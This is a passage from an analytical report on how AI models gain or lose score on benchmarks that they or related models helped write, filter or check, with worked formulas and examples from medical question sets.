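| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.5% | 64.3% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.0% | 59.0% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.0% | 55.8% | 53.6% |
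| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2% | 54.2% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.0% | 51.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.8% | 41.3% | 36.4% |

DeepSeek V3 gained little or nothing from having written the distractors. It lost 10.1 points on the graph-guided ones, while the other five models lost between 10.4 and 11.6. On the distractors it wrote without the graph, it lost 8.0 points, more than four of the other five did. The models ranked in the same order in all three conditions. These results cover only one generator, but they suggest that self-bias may be small when people write the question and the correct answer and the model supplies only the wrong options.

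The lower scores do not show that the new distractors are better, because a distractor that is also correct would lower accuracy too. Apart from excluding the answer's own nodes and instructing the model, the method does not check that a new option is wrong. The steering can also lead towards other right answers. In the earlier asthma example, the program would exclude the correct answer, propranolol, and then prefer nodes close in meaning to "asthma" and "propranolol" together, such as timolol, which is also contraindicated.

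On MedXpertQA, the hardest of the six sets, the new distractors made the questions easier for every model. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 21.7% with the original options to 30.1% with the graph-guided distractors and 37.6% with those it wrote alone.

### A childhood-illness guideline as a graph

Clinical guidelines are a better source than knowledge graphs for questions about what to do next, because they specify the patient's age, how severe the illness is and when to follow up. A knowledge graph link such as "amoxicillin – treats – pneumonia" leaves out these details.

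*From Guidelines to Guarantees* (Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture, 2025) turns a World Health Organization (WHO) handbook into a graph. The handbook has 80 pages of flowcharts and checklists for health workers managing childhood illness. The Gates Foundation team first tried to extract the rules with PDF software and language models, but these missed important relationships because the handbook expresses much of its logic through colours and nested branches. One of the three, a physician with over 15 years of practice who had used the guideline in sub-Saharan Africa, then built the graph by hand.

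The graph has more than 200 nodes and more than 300 links, which connect 31 conditions to symptoms, treatments, follow-up times and levels of severity. A program generates the questions from four templates for each of five question types. It randomly chooses an age within the range for the condition and three distractors. No language model writes any part of the item. Because the age, template and distractors vary, the program can produce new versions whenever someone runs a test. It can also use a new edition of the guideline once a clinician has updated the graph.

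The distractor rule has a gap, though. Let τ be the type of answer, such as a treatment, and α the age group. The program collects the set N(τ, α), which contains every treatment that the graph links to any condition in that age group. It then removes the keyed answer v and draws distractors from what remains:

P = N(τ, α) \ {v}

If the graph lists three treatments for the condition, the other two stay in the pool and can appear as "wrong" options. The program could prevent this by removing the whole set of answers that the graph links to the condition, N(τ, c), where c is the condition:

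P = N(τ, α) \ N(τ, c)

One published example asks what a 21-month-old with convulsions most likely has. The key is "Very Severe Disease", and the distractors include "Severe Pneumonia or Very Severe Disease" and "Very Severe Febrile Disease with no Malaria Risk". In the WHO guideline, convulsions are a general danger sign, which is enough to classify a child with a cough under the first distractor and a child with a fever under the second. The question mentions neither cough nor fever, so the key may be the best answer, but these two distractors are not clearly wrong.

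The physician who built the graph also reviewed 432 generated questions, including their distractors. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody else has validated the graph. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.0% on the questions, o4-mini 67.5% and GPT-5.2 66.3%. All five models did best at naming a condition from a symptom, and the three strongest scored only 51% to 60% on severity and follow-up. Accuracy also depended heavily on wording, and with one follow-up template it ranged from 14% to 57% across the models. No clinicians other than the graph's builder took the test, so it is unclear how many of the models' errors reflect gaps in their knowledge rather than unclear questions or defensible distractors.

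### When a model reads the source

Building a graph by hand takes a specialist a long time, even for one 80-page handbook, so other teams have a language model read the source. *HealthBranches* (Cosentino, Defilippo and colleagues, 2025) did this with medical textbooks. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) and *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did it with hundreds or thousands of guidelines. The table shows who extracted the graph or the rules in each design and who checked the extraction.

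| Design | Who extracted | Who checked the extraction |
|---|---|---|
| WHO harness (Lundin and colleagues) | One physician | The same physician |
| ShatterMed-QA (Zi and colleagues) | An automatic pipeline with a language model | No reported check of the links; physicians reviewed finished questions |
| HealthBranches (Cosentino and colleagues) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | No separate check; GPT-4o and a person reviewed 1,203 finished items with their paths |
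| MedGuideX (Shen and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, then automatic tests of the code |
| MEGA-CDP (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | A language model and human reviewers, on samples |

HealthBranches has 4,063 patient cases in 17 medical fields. Its source textbooks pair each explanation with a decision chart. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the pages and writes the chart as a tree, and is instructed to use the text wherever a branch is unclear or missing. A program then lists the paths from the tree's root to its end points and keeps up to two for each end point. Gemini standardises the wording of the paths and may use its own medical knowledge to clarify ambiguous steps. It then writes the patient case, the correct answer and four distractors. Listing the paths is the main symbolic step, and Gemini's parametric knowledge can enter before and after it.

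In one faulty item, a 58-year-old man has a small lung nodule that has not changed in three years. The recorded path leads from the question of whether the nodule has been stable for more than two years directly to a referral for chest surgery, so the answer key was surgery. GPT-4o's response noted that a stable nodule is probably benign, and the corrected key is no further follow-up. Gemini most likely lost the "yes" and "no" labels when it copied the chart, or attached surgery to the wrong branch. A program that compared the key with the path would have accepted the original item, because surgery follows from the path as recorded.

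Reviewers found this error because the evaluated models' answers had disagreed with the key. Cosentino and colleagues selected the 1,203 questions that Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and at least half of the other models had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o with web search reviewed these questions first, followed by a human. They altered more than half, most often by changing the answer or the options. Nearly 2,900 of the final items never went through this audit. If Gemini misread a chart in a way that matched an error that other models already made, their answers would have agreed with the wrong key and nobody would have reviewed the item.

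The selection also favours one evaluated model. Llama 3.3 70B had missed every question in the audit, so correcting the key could only raise its score, but could lower other models' scores. Llama came first with 75.8%, ahead of Phi-4 with 73.2%. It was also five times the size of any other model in the ranking, so it might well have led anyway.

Separately, 23 physicians, specialists and medical students gave 137 ratings of randomly selected questions, averaging 13.8 out of 15. Students, who gave 102 of the ratings, scored questions higher than the specialists did. Six questions scored below 9.

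Shen and colleagues turned clinical guidelines into programs to make training questions for MedGuideX, a medical language model. The same method could produce benchmark questions. GPT-5.4 extracted recommendations from 841 guideline documents and converted each recommendation into a decision tree, with conditions such as "age at least 65". It then checked whether each tree was complete and supported by the guideline, and rejected about a quarter of them. A fixed converter turned the remaining trees into Python functions, of which 2,793 passed automatic tests.

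A program makes a question by choosing values for the patient's age, test results and other variables, then runs the function to get the answer. It can also change one value and run the function again, which produces a pair of questions about how the decision should change. The set has 4,963 questions of the first kind and 5,028 of the second. GPT-5.4 also writes the explanations for the answers.

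Computing the answers seems worthwhile. Shen and colleagues trained the same small model on matched questions, once with answers written directly from the guideline text and once with answers computed by the functions. The model trained on computed answers scored 3.3 points higher on MedQA and 2.2 points higher on MedCaseReasoning, a set of published case reports. These results measure how useful the data are for training, and only indirectly how often the answers are right.

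When Shen and colleagues reran all the functions, every stored answer came out the same, but a reproducible answer can still contradict its source guideline. They compared one rule with its source, a guideline on kidney infections in children, and found an error. The guideline calls for a catheter if staff cannot reliably collect a clean urine sample in the ordinary way. The function could recommend both methods at once. Correcting it changed four of the six paired questions based on that rule. This was a targeted check of a single rule, so it gives no error rate for the other 2,792.

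Chen and colleagues built their benchmark, MEGA-CDP, with a similar method on a larger scale. GPT-5.2 converted 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into trees and wrote a patient case for each of the 42,353 paths through them. The team excluded guidelines that relied mainly on flowcharts, the kind of material that automatic extraction had failed to handle in the WHO handbook. A language model and human reviewers inspected the paths and cases from 500 guidelines and found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the paths and 1% of the cases.

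Those rates may be too optimistic. The inspection focused on whether the tree, the path and the case agreed with one another. If GPT-5.2 had misread a guideline, all three would contain the same mistake and still agree. The evaluated models were given the full guideline, yet even the best chose the recorded final decision in only 75.8% of cases. Long guidelines are hard to apply, so many of these failures are probably real model errors, but a correct answer would also be marked as a failure if the answer key were wrong.

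The benchmark also uses GPT-5.4 Mini as a judge to score how closely a model's reasoning steps match the recorded path. GPT-5.4, which is related to both the generator and the judge, had the best path score when it received the whole case at once, but ranked only eleventh of 16 for the final decision. This pattern could arise if the related models break guidelines into steps in a similar way, though GPT-5.4 may simply follow the written steps more closely than the other models do. In a second version of the test, where models had to ask for the patient's details one at a time, GPT-5.4 fell to tenth place for matching the path.

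## Why a model scores higher on a benchmark it wrote

GPT-5.4 leads in matching the paths that GPT-5.2 wrote for MEGA-CDP. This could be because it has an unfair advantage or because it is a strong model. To tell which, researchers need its score on a comparable benchmark that neither it nor a related model wrote.

### How to measure self-bias

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, turned this comparison into a formula. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so comparing a model's raw accuracy on two of them says little. The formula instead divides the model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same benchmark:

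R = accuracy of the model / mean accuracy of the reference models

Self-bias, B, is this relative score on the benchmark the model wrote, minus its relative score on a human-made benchmark for the same task:

B = R(own benchmark) − R(human-made benchmark)

Suppose a model scores 66% on a human-made benchmark where the reference models average 60%. Its relative score is 66 divided by 60, or 1.10. On a harder benchmark that it wrote, the model scores 60% and the reference models average 50%, so its relative score is 1.20. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.10, even though its accuracy fell.

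The main experiment used seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model wrote one benchmark in mathematics and one in language understanding, then answered all seven models' questions. The human-made counterparts were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The models wrote their questions with BenchMaker, a method from *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* by Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026). The generator answers each of its own questions several times. If its most common answer differs from the answer key, it compares the reasoning behind the two and keeps one.

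The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These are differences in relative scores, so where the reference models average 60%, they correspond to about 6 and 3.5 percentage points. The seven models also served as the reference group, which slightly lowers the measured bias because a model's inflated score also raises the average it is compared with.

The size of the effect depends on the setup. With a larger pool of 16 reference models, the averages were 0.121 and 0.080, and 0.110 on a third task, commonsense reasoning. A simpler way of generating questions gave 0.143, 0.115 and 0.109 on the same three tasks. All seven generators are now old, and none of the tasks was specifically medical. MMLU-Pro includes some medical questions, but Yuan and colleagues give no separate result for them.

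### Topics, wording and wrong keys

A model could score higher on a benchmark it wrote for three reasons. It may choose topics it can answer questions on well. In cardiology, for example, it might favour the conditions that appear most in its training data. It may word the questions in a way that is easy for it to interpret. It may also record a wrong answer as the key, then give the same wrong answer when tested.

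Yuan and colleagues tried to isolate each of these by changing one part of the benchmark at a time.

| Source | What the test benchmark contained | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Human-written questions reworded by the model, with human keys | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Topics | The model's questions, reworded and answered by a stand-in for humans | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong keys | Human-written questions with the model's keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |

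Wrong answer keys made up about 67% of the sum of the three sources in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The three sources add up to more than the total self-bias (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics, and 0.068 against 0.058 in language understanding), so these percentages are not shares of that total.

The wrong-key test may exaggerate the effect of wrong keys. The model had to answer human-written questions, and every question it got wrong became an item with a wrong key. A model that writes its own questions can stick to those it can answer, and BenchMaker gives it a chance to correct the key. Even so, the gap between wrong keys and the other two sources is large in both tasks.

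The estimate for topics is the least certain because it relied on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to reword and answer every model's questions. Hiring people to do this was impractical. o3-mini has its own habits and errors, and OpenAI also developed two of the seven generators, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If o3-mini shared some of their errors, its answers would have favoured them. The estimates for wording and wrong keys avoid this problem because they are based on human-written questions and comparisons with human keys.

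### How much a wrong key is worth

A short calculation shows why wrong keys matter so much. Let e be the share of items with a wrong key. On the other items, a share of 1 − e, the model scores when it answers correctly, which happens with probability a. On the wrongly keyed items it scores only when it repeats the wrong answer in the key, which happens with probability r. Its expected score is therefore

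S = (1 − e)a + er

The table applies this to a benchmark in which 10% of the keys are wrong. All the numbers are invented.

| Evaluated model | Accuracy on correctly keyed items (a) | Chance of repeating a wrong key (r) | Score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Related model | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Unrelated model | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Model that is always right | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 |

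The first three models have the same level of knowledge, but the generator scores four points higher than the unrelated one. If the reference models all scored 0.75 and every model tied on a human-made benchmark, the generator's self-bias would be 0.79/0.75 − 1, or about 0.05. That is close to the measured average for language understanding, so error rates of roughly this size could produce a bias as large as the one observed.

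The model that is always right loses a point on every wrongly keyed item, so it can't score above 0.90. A generator with an accuracy of 0.95 on the correctly keyed items and the same r of 0.70 would score higher, at 0.925.

Subtracting one model's score from another's separates real ability from shared error. With G for the generator and U for an unrelated model,

S(G) − S(U) = (1 − e)(a(G) − a(U)) + e(r(G) − r(U))

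The first term is the real difference in accuracy, slightly reduced. The second is the generator's bonus for repeating its own mistakes. The generator still comes first if it is the less accurate model, as long as the gap in accuracy is smaller than

e(r(G) − r(U)) / (1 − e)

With the numbers in the table, this limit is 0.044, so a generator with an accuracy of 0.76 would narrowly beat an unrelated model with an accuracy of 0.80. A margin like this would decide many rankings, since the two best models on MedQA were one question apart.

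The size of the bonus depends on how many keys are wrong. In the BenchMaker paper, Yuan and colleagues checked 80 generated items by hand and found three wrong keys and three confusing questions. In the Silencer experiments, o3-mini marked 12% of the keys in the mathematics benchmarks as wrong, from 7% for the best generator to 18% for the worst. If the generator's r is 0.40 higher than another model's, 4% wrong keys would give it a bonus of about 1.5 points, and 12% would give it about 5.

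The BenchMaker paper uses the same formula to argue that wrong keys do not affect which of two models ranks higher. It assumes that both models match the wrong keys equally often, so the second term disappears and wrong keys narrow the gap between the models without reversing it. This assumption is fair for two models that are equally distant from the generator, but not when one of them is the generator, a case the paper does not consider.

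### Why the generator repeats its own keys

A generator's r is likely to be high because it answers from the same knowledge that it used to set the key. Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question. If the same model set the key, the chance that its answer matches is the sum of pᵢ(y)² over all possible answers. If model j set the key, the chance is the sum of pᵢ(y)pⱼ(y). For a group of T models, the average match with their own keys exceeds the average match with the keys of a randomly chosen member by

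(1/2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²

A sum of squares can't be negative, and this one is zero only if all the models answer in exactly the same way.

For example, model A might choose the first of two possible answers to a question 90% of the time and model B 30% of the time, both when writing the answer key and when taking the test. A then matches its own key with probability 0.82 and B matches its own with probability 0.58, an average of 0.70. Each matches the other's key with probability 0.34. The average over all four pairings is 0.52, so being scored against their own keys raises the models' average score by 0.18, regardless of which answer is correct.

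The proof concerns the average over a group, so it does not guarantee that every generator scores higher on its own benchmark. Suppose a model answers "propranolol" 60% of the time and "timolol" 40% of the time. It has a 0.52 probability of matching its own key and a 0.60 probability of matching the key of a model that always answers "propranolol".

The proof also assumes that a model sets keys in the same way as it answers questions. That is plausible when the generator relies on its parametric knowledge for both, but less so when it writes questions from a textbook page that it isn't given during the test. The wrong key in HealthBranches, which gave surgery as the answer for a man with a stable lung nodule, was probably a mistake in copying a chart. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made the mistake, might well answer correctly if asked directly about such a patient. It would then lose a point, as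 would any other model that knew the right answer. A generator therefore gains mainly from errors in its parametric knowledge, and much less from occasional mistakes in writing the keys.

When a program computes the answer key from a knowledge graph, the generator has no special tendency to repeat the graph's errors. It should therefore gain almost nothing from wrong keys, which leaves only the smaller effects of topics and wording. This fits the result for DeepSeek V3, which gained little or nothing from writing distractors for questions with human keys.

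### Writing the test and judging the answers

When a free-text task has no fixed answer key, the generator can't benefit from repeating one, but it can still write a test that favors it. If it also acts as the judge, it can score its own answers too high. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured these two effects separately in machine translation.

The study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, mostly on translation into English from four languages in which models are relatively weak: Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo. For each language, each model wrote 200 texts, and all three models translated them. In one condition, the models wrote the texts and MetricX-QE, a separate scoring program, rated the translations. In another, people had written the texts and the models only judged the translations. In the last, each model both wrote texts and judged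 translations.

The bias measure is the rank a model receives from its own test or judgement minus its average rank from the other two models' tests or judgements. First place is rank 1, so a negative number means the model favours itself.

| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judged the answers | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
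| Did both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When the models both wrote the test and scored the translations, each ranked its own translations first on average. The bias was smaller, between a tenth and a quarter of a rank, when they only wrote the test and MetricX-QE did the scoring. MetricX-QE used no answer key, so wrong keys cannot explain that bias. This suggests that a test's topics and wording can favour the model that generated it even when every other part of the evaluation is independent.

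Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing the test and from judging compound. All three models showed more bias when they did both jobs than when they only wrote the test. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed more bias when they only judged than when they did both, which does not fit a simple sum of the two biases. The judging condition used different texts, however, and Xu and colleagues caution against comparing it directly with the others.

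The measure also has a weakness, because it treats the other two models' rankings as correct. If GPT-4.1 favours itself, it pushes Gemini down in its ranking, which makes Gemini's ranking of itself look more inflated than it is. Some of each model's measured bias may therefore come from bias in the other two models' rankings.

The bias from writing the texts seems to depend on how well a model writes in the language. When the models wrote in English for translation into Aymara and Bemba, the bias was close to zero (0.02, 0.05 and −0.08). In its weaker languages, each model reused a narrow set of phrases. About 22% of Gemini's texts contained long repetitions, and one Aymara text repeated the same word dozens of times. Xu and colleagues also compared each model's 50 most repetitive texts with its 50 most varied. The bias was smaller on the varied texts, falling from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini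 and from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude.

When the models had to supply a reference translation with each text, they wrote texts that were easier to translate. For Gemini's Bemba texts, the error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7. A generator that has to supply an answer with every question may likewise avoid questions it finds hard. This is a bias only if the chosen questions are easier for the generator than for other models, and the error scores alone do not show that they are.

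These results suggest that wording matters little for medical benchmarks in English, and Silencer also reports small values for wording. The larger concern is using the generator, or a related model, to judge free-text answers, as MEGA-CDP does.

### Which models count as related

Self-bias can extend to models other than the generator, but it is not obvious which ones. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish three relationships that can distort an evaluation:

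- **The same model.** One model does both jobs, such as writing and judging.
- **Inheritance.** A developer builds one model from the other, either by training it further or by training a new model on its output.
- **The same family.** The models are different versions or sizes from one series of releases, usually with similar designs and overlapping training data.

Preference leakage occurs when a judge model favours a "student" model because the student was trained on answers from the judge or a related model. To test for it, researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained small student models on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the students' responses head to head. These experiments tested models as judges rather than as benchmark authors.

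The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate under its related judge with its average win rate under both judges in the pair. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under the related judge and 40% under the other, its average is 50%, so its win rate under the related judge is 20% above that average (10/50). The final score averages this relative difference over the two students.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
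|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, a student model trained on the judge's answers generated the training data for a new student. The judge's preference was almost as strong after these two rounds of training. Belonging to the same model family had much less effect, especially when one model was from an older series and the other from a newer one.

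All the figures in the table come from one pair of models, GPT-4o and Gemini, with one type of student. The choice of pair made a large difference. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, the score was between −0.1% and 1.7% even when the judge had written the training data. A close relationship can therefore lead to bias but doesn't always do so.

The percentages do not carry over to a multiple-choice medical benchmark, because it has no judge. Li and colleagues also found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. But the three relationships are still useful, because each is a reason a model might share the generator's errors. A student trained on a generator's answers may learn some of its errors, which would place the student's r between the generator's and an unrelated model's, as in the invented example above. An unrelated model's r is not zero either, because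 models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

Inheritance is the hardest relationship for outsiders to detect because many developers do not disclose what they trained a model on. When asked to pick out their own students' responses, the judges did about as well as random guessing. But a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written a response was right 82% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable habits of style or format.

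### When the sign reverses

A model can also show a negative self-bias, doing relatively worse on its own benchmark than on the human-made one. This can happen if the model saw the human-made benchmark in training, because its relative score there is then too high, and subtracting it makes the self-bias look too small. For example, if leaked questions raise a model's relative score on the human-made benchmark from 1.10 to 1.20, a relative score of 1.15 on its own benchmark gives a self-bias of −0.05 instead of 0.05.

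Yuan and colleagues give this explanation for several models that did relatively poorly on most of the generated benchmarks. A statistical test flagged two of the seven models as contaminated in mathematics and four in language understanding. However, the test predicts a model's score on the human-made benchmark from scores on generated ones and treats any excess as contamination, so it relies on the same gap it is supposed to explain. A model that handles generated questions badly for some other reason would look contaminated too. The same problem would arise if MedQA were the human-made benchmark, because its questions have long been online.

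Filtering can also reverse the generator's advantage. Many builders use models to discard items, and the filtering model's own score rises or falls depending on which items they discard. Suppose the generator does the filtering, and its answers agree with the key on 800 of 1,000 items. If the builders want a harder test and discard half of the 800, its score falls from 80% to 67% (400 of 600). If they instead treat disagreement as a sign of a faulty item and discard half of the other 200, its score rises to 89% (800 of 900).

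BenchMaker lets the generator revise answer keys that conflict with its usual answer, which favours the generator. It also uses the items that the generator most often gets wrong as examples for writing harder ones, which works against it. The Silencer experiments still found a positive self-bias with both steps in place.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a difficulty filter can never help a model that takes part in it, provided that the builders score the same answers they used for filtering. Suppose a panel of models votes and the builders keep only the questions that few members solve. If model M replaces an outside model on the panel, the selection changes only for questions where the two models disagree and the other votes are close enough for that one vote to decide. The change adds questions that M failed and removes questions that M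 solved, so M's score on the selected questions falls, or stays the same if there are no such cases.

The penalty depends mainly on the size of the panel. In Li's simulations with stored results from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, a model lost 4.1 points in a panel of eight and 0.4 in a panel of 96. On MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark from which MMLU-Pro took many of its questions, the loss was 6.5 points with eight models and 1.0 with 64.

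Part of the penalty remained when the panel voted with answers to one version of the BigCodeBench prompts and Li scored answers to another: the members of an eight-model panel still lost 1.2 points. Related models that had no vote scored about 0.7 points lower when four of the eight panel members came from their line than when the panel was more varied. This small loss is the counterpart of the advantage that related models may gain from shared wrong keys.

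MMLU-Pro shows the same pattern in a published benchmark. Its builders removed questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly, and four of the eight came from the Llama 2 line. As a group, five panel members with stored results scored 1.7 points lower on the surviving MMLU questions than similar models outside the panel, though Llama 2 13B lost 5.4 points and Yi 6B gained 1.1. The stored answers were not the ones used to filter the questions, so the proof does not rule out a gain. Li also could not separate the effect of the filter from that of the human review that followed it.

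*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), which predates these benchmarks, reports tests in which one model filtered the questions for a set of others. Filtering never raised the ranking of a model built on the same pretrained base as the filter, and sometimes lowered it.

### Filtering in medical benchmarks

*MediQAl* (2025), a French medical question set, used a particularly strict filter for its multiple-choice questions. Three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, answered every question, and the builders removed a question from the test sets if any of the three got it right. If one of these models gave the same answers again, it would score zero, so its score would be almost useless as a measure of its medical knowledge. Larger models from the same families might also be at a slight disadvantage.

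Such a filter also raises the share of wrong keys. A competent model often disagrees with a wrong key because the model is right, so wrongly keyed questions survive more often than sound ones. The earlier table includes an unrelated model with an accuracy of 0.80 and an r of 0.30, tested with 10% wrong keys. If every question on which that model matches the key is discarded, 20% of the correctly keyed questions survive, compared with 70% of the wrongly keyed ones, and the share of wrong keys rises from 10% to 28%. If the generator did the filtering, with its r of 0.70, only 30% of the wrongly keyed questions would survive and the share would be 14%. The generator would remove many of the wrong keys that benefit it, but also most of the sound questions that it can answer.

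*MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) is a less clear case. It started with 37,543 questions from medical exams and other professional sources. Filters based on human responses and difficulty ratings reduced these to 10,146, and eight models then helped to cut them to 4,737. The builders removed a question if any of the smaller models answered it correctly in all four attempts, and kept it if every model failed. The paper does not specify how they handled the other questions, which matters for the two strongest filter models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

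In the text-only part of the benchmark, the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet filtered questions, helped to reword them and write new distractors, and then took the test. It scored 21.3%, below Llama 3.3 70B (24.5%) and DeepSeek V3 (24.2%), which had no part in the filtering. This is consistent with a penalty for models used in filtering, but GPT-4o scored 30.4%, the highest among the models without extended reasoning, even though an earlier version of it had been on the filtering panel and the evaluated version had also helped to write distractors.

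Li's proof does not settle the matter, because the questions changed after the vote. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded them and expanded most of the text-only questions to ten options, so Zuo and colleagues scored different answers from the ones used in the filter. A direct test would compare each model's relative score before and after filtering, but the paper does not report that comparison. MedXpertQA has the conditions for a penalty, but its published scores do not establish that one occurred. Its questions and answer keys also came from human sources, so its ranking can't show how a difficulty filter would affect a model that had written the whole benchmark.

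## Construction errors that a related model does not catch

MediQAl and MedXpertQA used models to discard questions that were too easy. Benchmark builders also use models, often the generator itself or a related one, to discard faulty questions. In one common method, a checker answers each question without seeing the key, and the builders keep the question if the checker's answer matches the key. This works well only if the generator and the checker make different mistakes, because a checker that makes the same mistakes accepts the wrong keys it should reject.

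### What agreement between two models is worth

Suppose a generator writes four-option questions and records a wrong key for a share p of them. A checker answers a share q of the questions wrongly. A wrong key survives only if both models are wrong and choose the same wrong option. Let s be the chance that they choose the same option when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability that a question has a wrong key and passes is

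pqs

If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the models are wrong together more often, and the probability becomes

[pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))] · s

The table compares three invented pairs of models in which each model is wrong on 10% of the questions. For the independent pair, s is 1/3, because there are three wrong options. For the correlated pair, ρ is 0.5 and s is 0.6. The last pair is a single model that always repeats its own answer.

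| Pair | Both wrong | Wrong key passes | The two models agree | Wrong keys among accepted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0% | 0.3% | 81.3% | 0.4% |
| Correlated | 5.5% | 3.3% | 88.8% | 3.7% |
| Same model | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100% | 10.0% |

An independent checker removes nearly all the wrong answer keys, while a checker whose errors correlate with the generator's lets through ten times as many. The benchmark's builders see only how often the checker agrees with the generator, and that rate is highest when the checker catches no errors.

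The remaining errors also favour the checker when it takes the test, because it gave each of these wrong keys as its own answer during checking and would gain a point by giving it again.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes on general-knowledge questions from two public leaderboards, using answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on Hugging Face. For each pair of models, the study calculated how often both chose the same wrong option on questions they had both answered wrongly. The average was 60% on HELM, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

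When two models on Hugging Face both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were related, by 6.6 percentage points for pairs from the same company and 7.6 points for pairs with the same base architecture. But choosing an unrelated checker offers limited protection, because accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

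Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key rather than in the models. If a leaderboard's key is wrong on a question, two models that give the right answer are counted as making the same error. This would make the most accurate models look more alike than they are. A tempting distractor can also mislead models that have little else in common, so a distractor that misled the generator may mislead an unrelated checker too.

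Kim and colleagues also replaced the HELM answer key with one model's answers, as builders do when they publish generated keys without review. Models stronger than that model then scored too low, and weaker ones scored too high, especially those from the same company, because they gained points for repeating its mistakes.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

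κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed probability that two models give the same answer, and c_exp is the same probability for two independent models of the same accuracy whose errors spread evenly over the wrong options. κ is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always give the same answer. In the table above, c_exp is 0.813 and c_obs for the correlated pair is 0.888, so κ is 0.40.

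Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing a reference answer. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this reflects accuracy, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

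Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Both teams tested models that are now old, so the exact rates may have changed, but more recent medical results also show strongly correlated errors. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared twelve models, the weakest of which got about 35% of the questions wrong. All twelve models missed the same 107 questions, compared with an expected 0.01 or so if they had all been as weak as that one and had made independent errors.

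Adding models to the panel therefore has limited benefit. A majority vote of all twelve was right on 88.0% of the questions, and the best single model on 88.3%. The best panel of four, chosen with hindsight, reached 89.4%. Correlated errors are part of the reason, but weak models can also outvote strong ones.

There is little direct evidence on whether a checker from another model family does better on medical questions. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs*, used GLM-4.5V to write questions about medical images and Qwen2.5-VL 72B to check them. The first stage of the check required, among other things, a single correct option and valid medical content. It rejected only 732 of 23,635 questions (3%), which could mean either that GLM-4.5V rarely made such errors or that Qwen rarely detected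 them.

Huang and colleagues also trained two small models on questions from different generator-checker pairs. The smaller model scored higher when Qwen had checked GLM's questions than when GLM had checked its own (55.9% against 54.6%), but the larger model scored slightly lower (57.6% against 58.1%). As with MedGuideX, training results are only indirect evidence about wrong answer keys.

### A model that answers its own questions again

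The cheapest checker is the generator itself. Ding, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Human-Verified Clinical Reasoning Dataset via a Human-LLM Hybrid Pipeline*, used DeepSeek-R1 in this way to build a Chinese medical question set:

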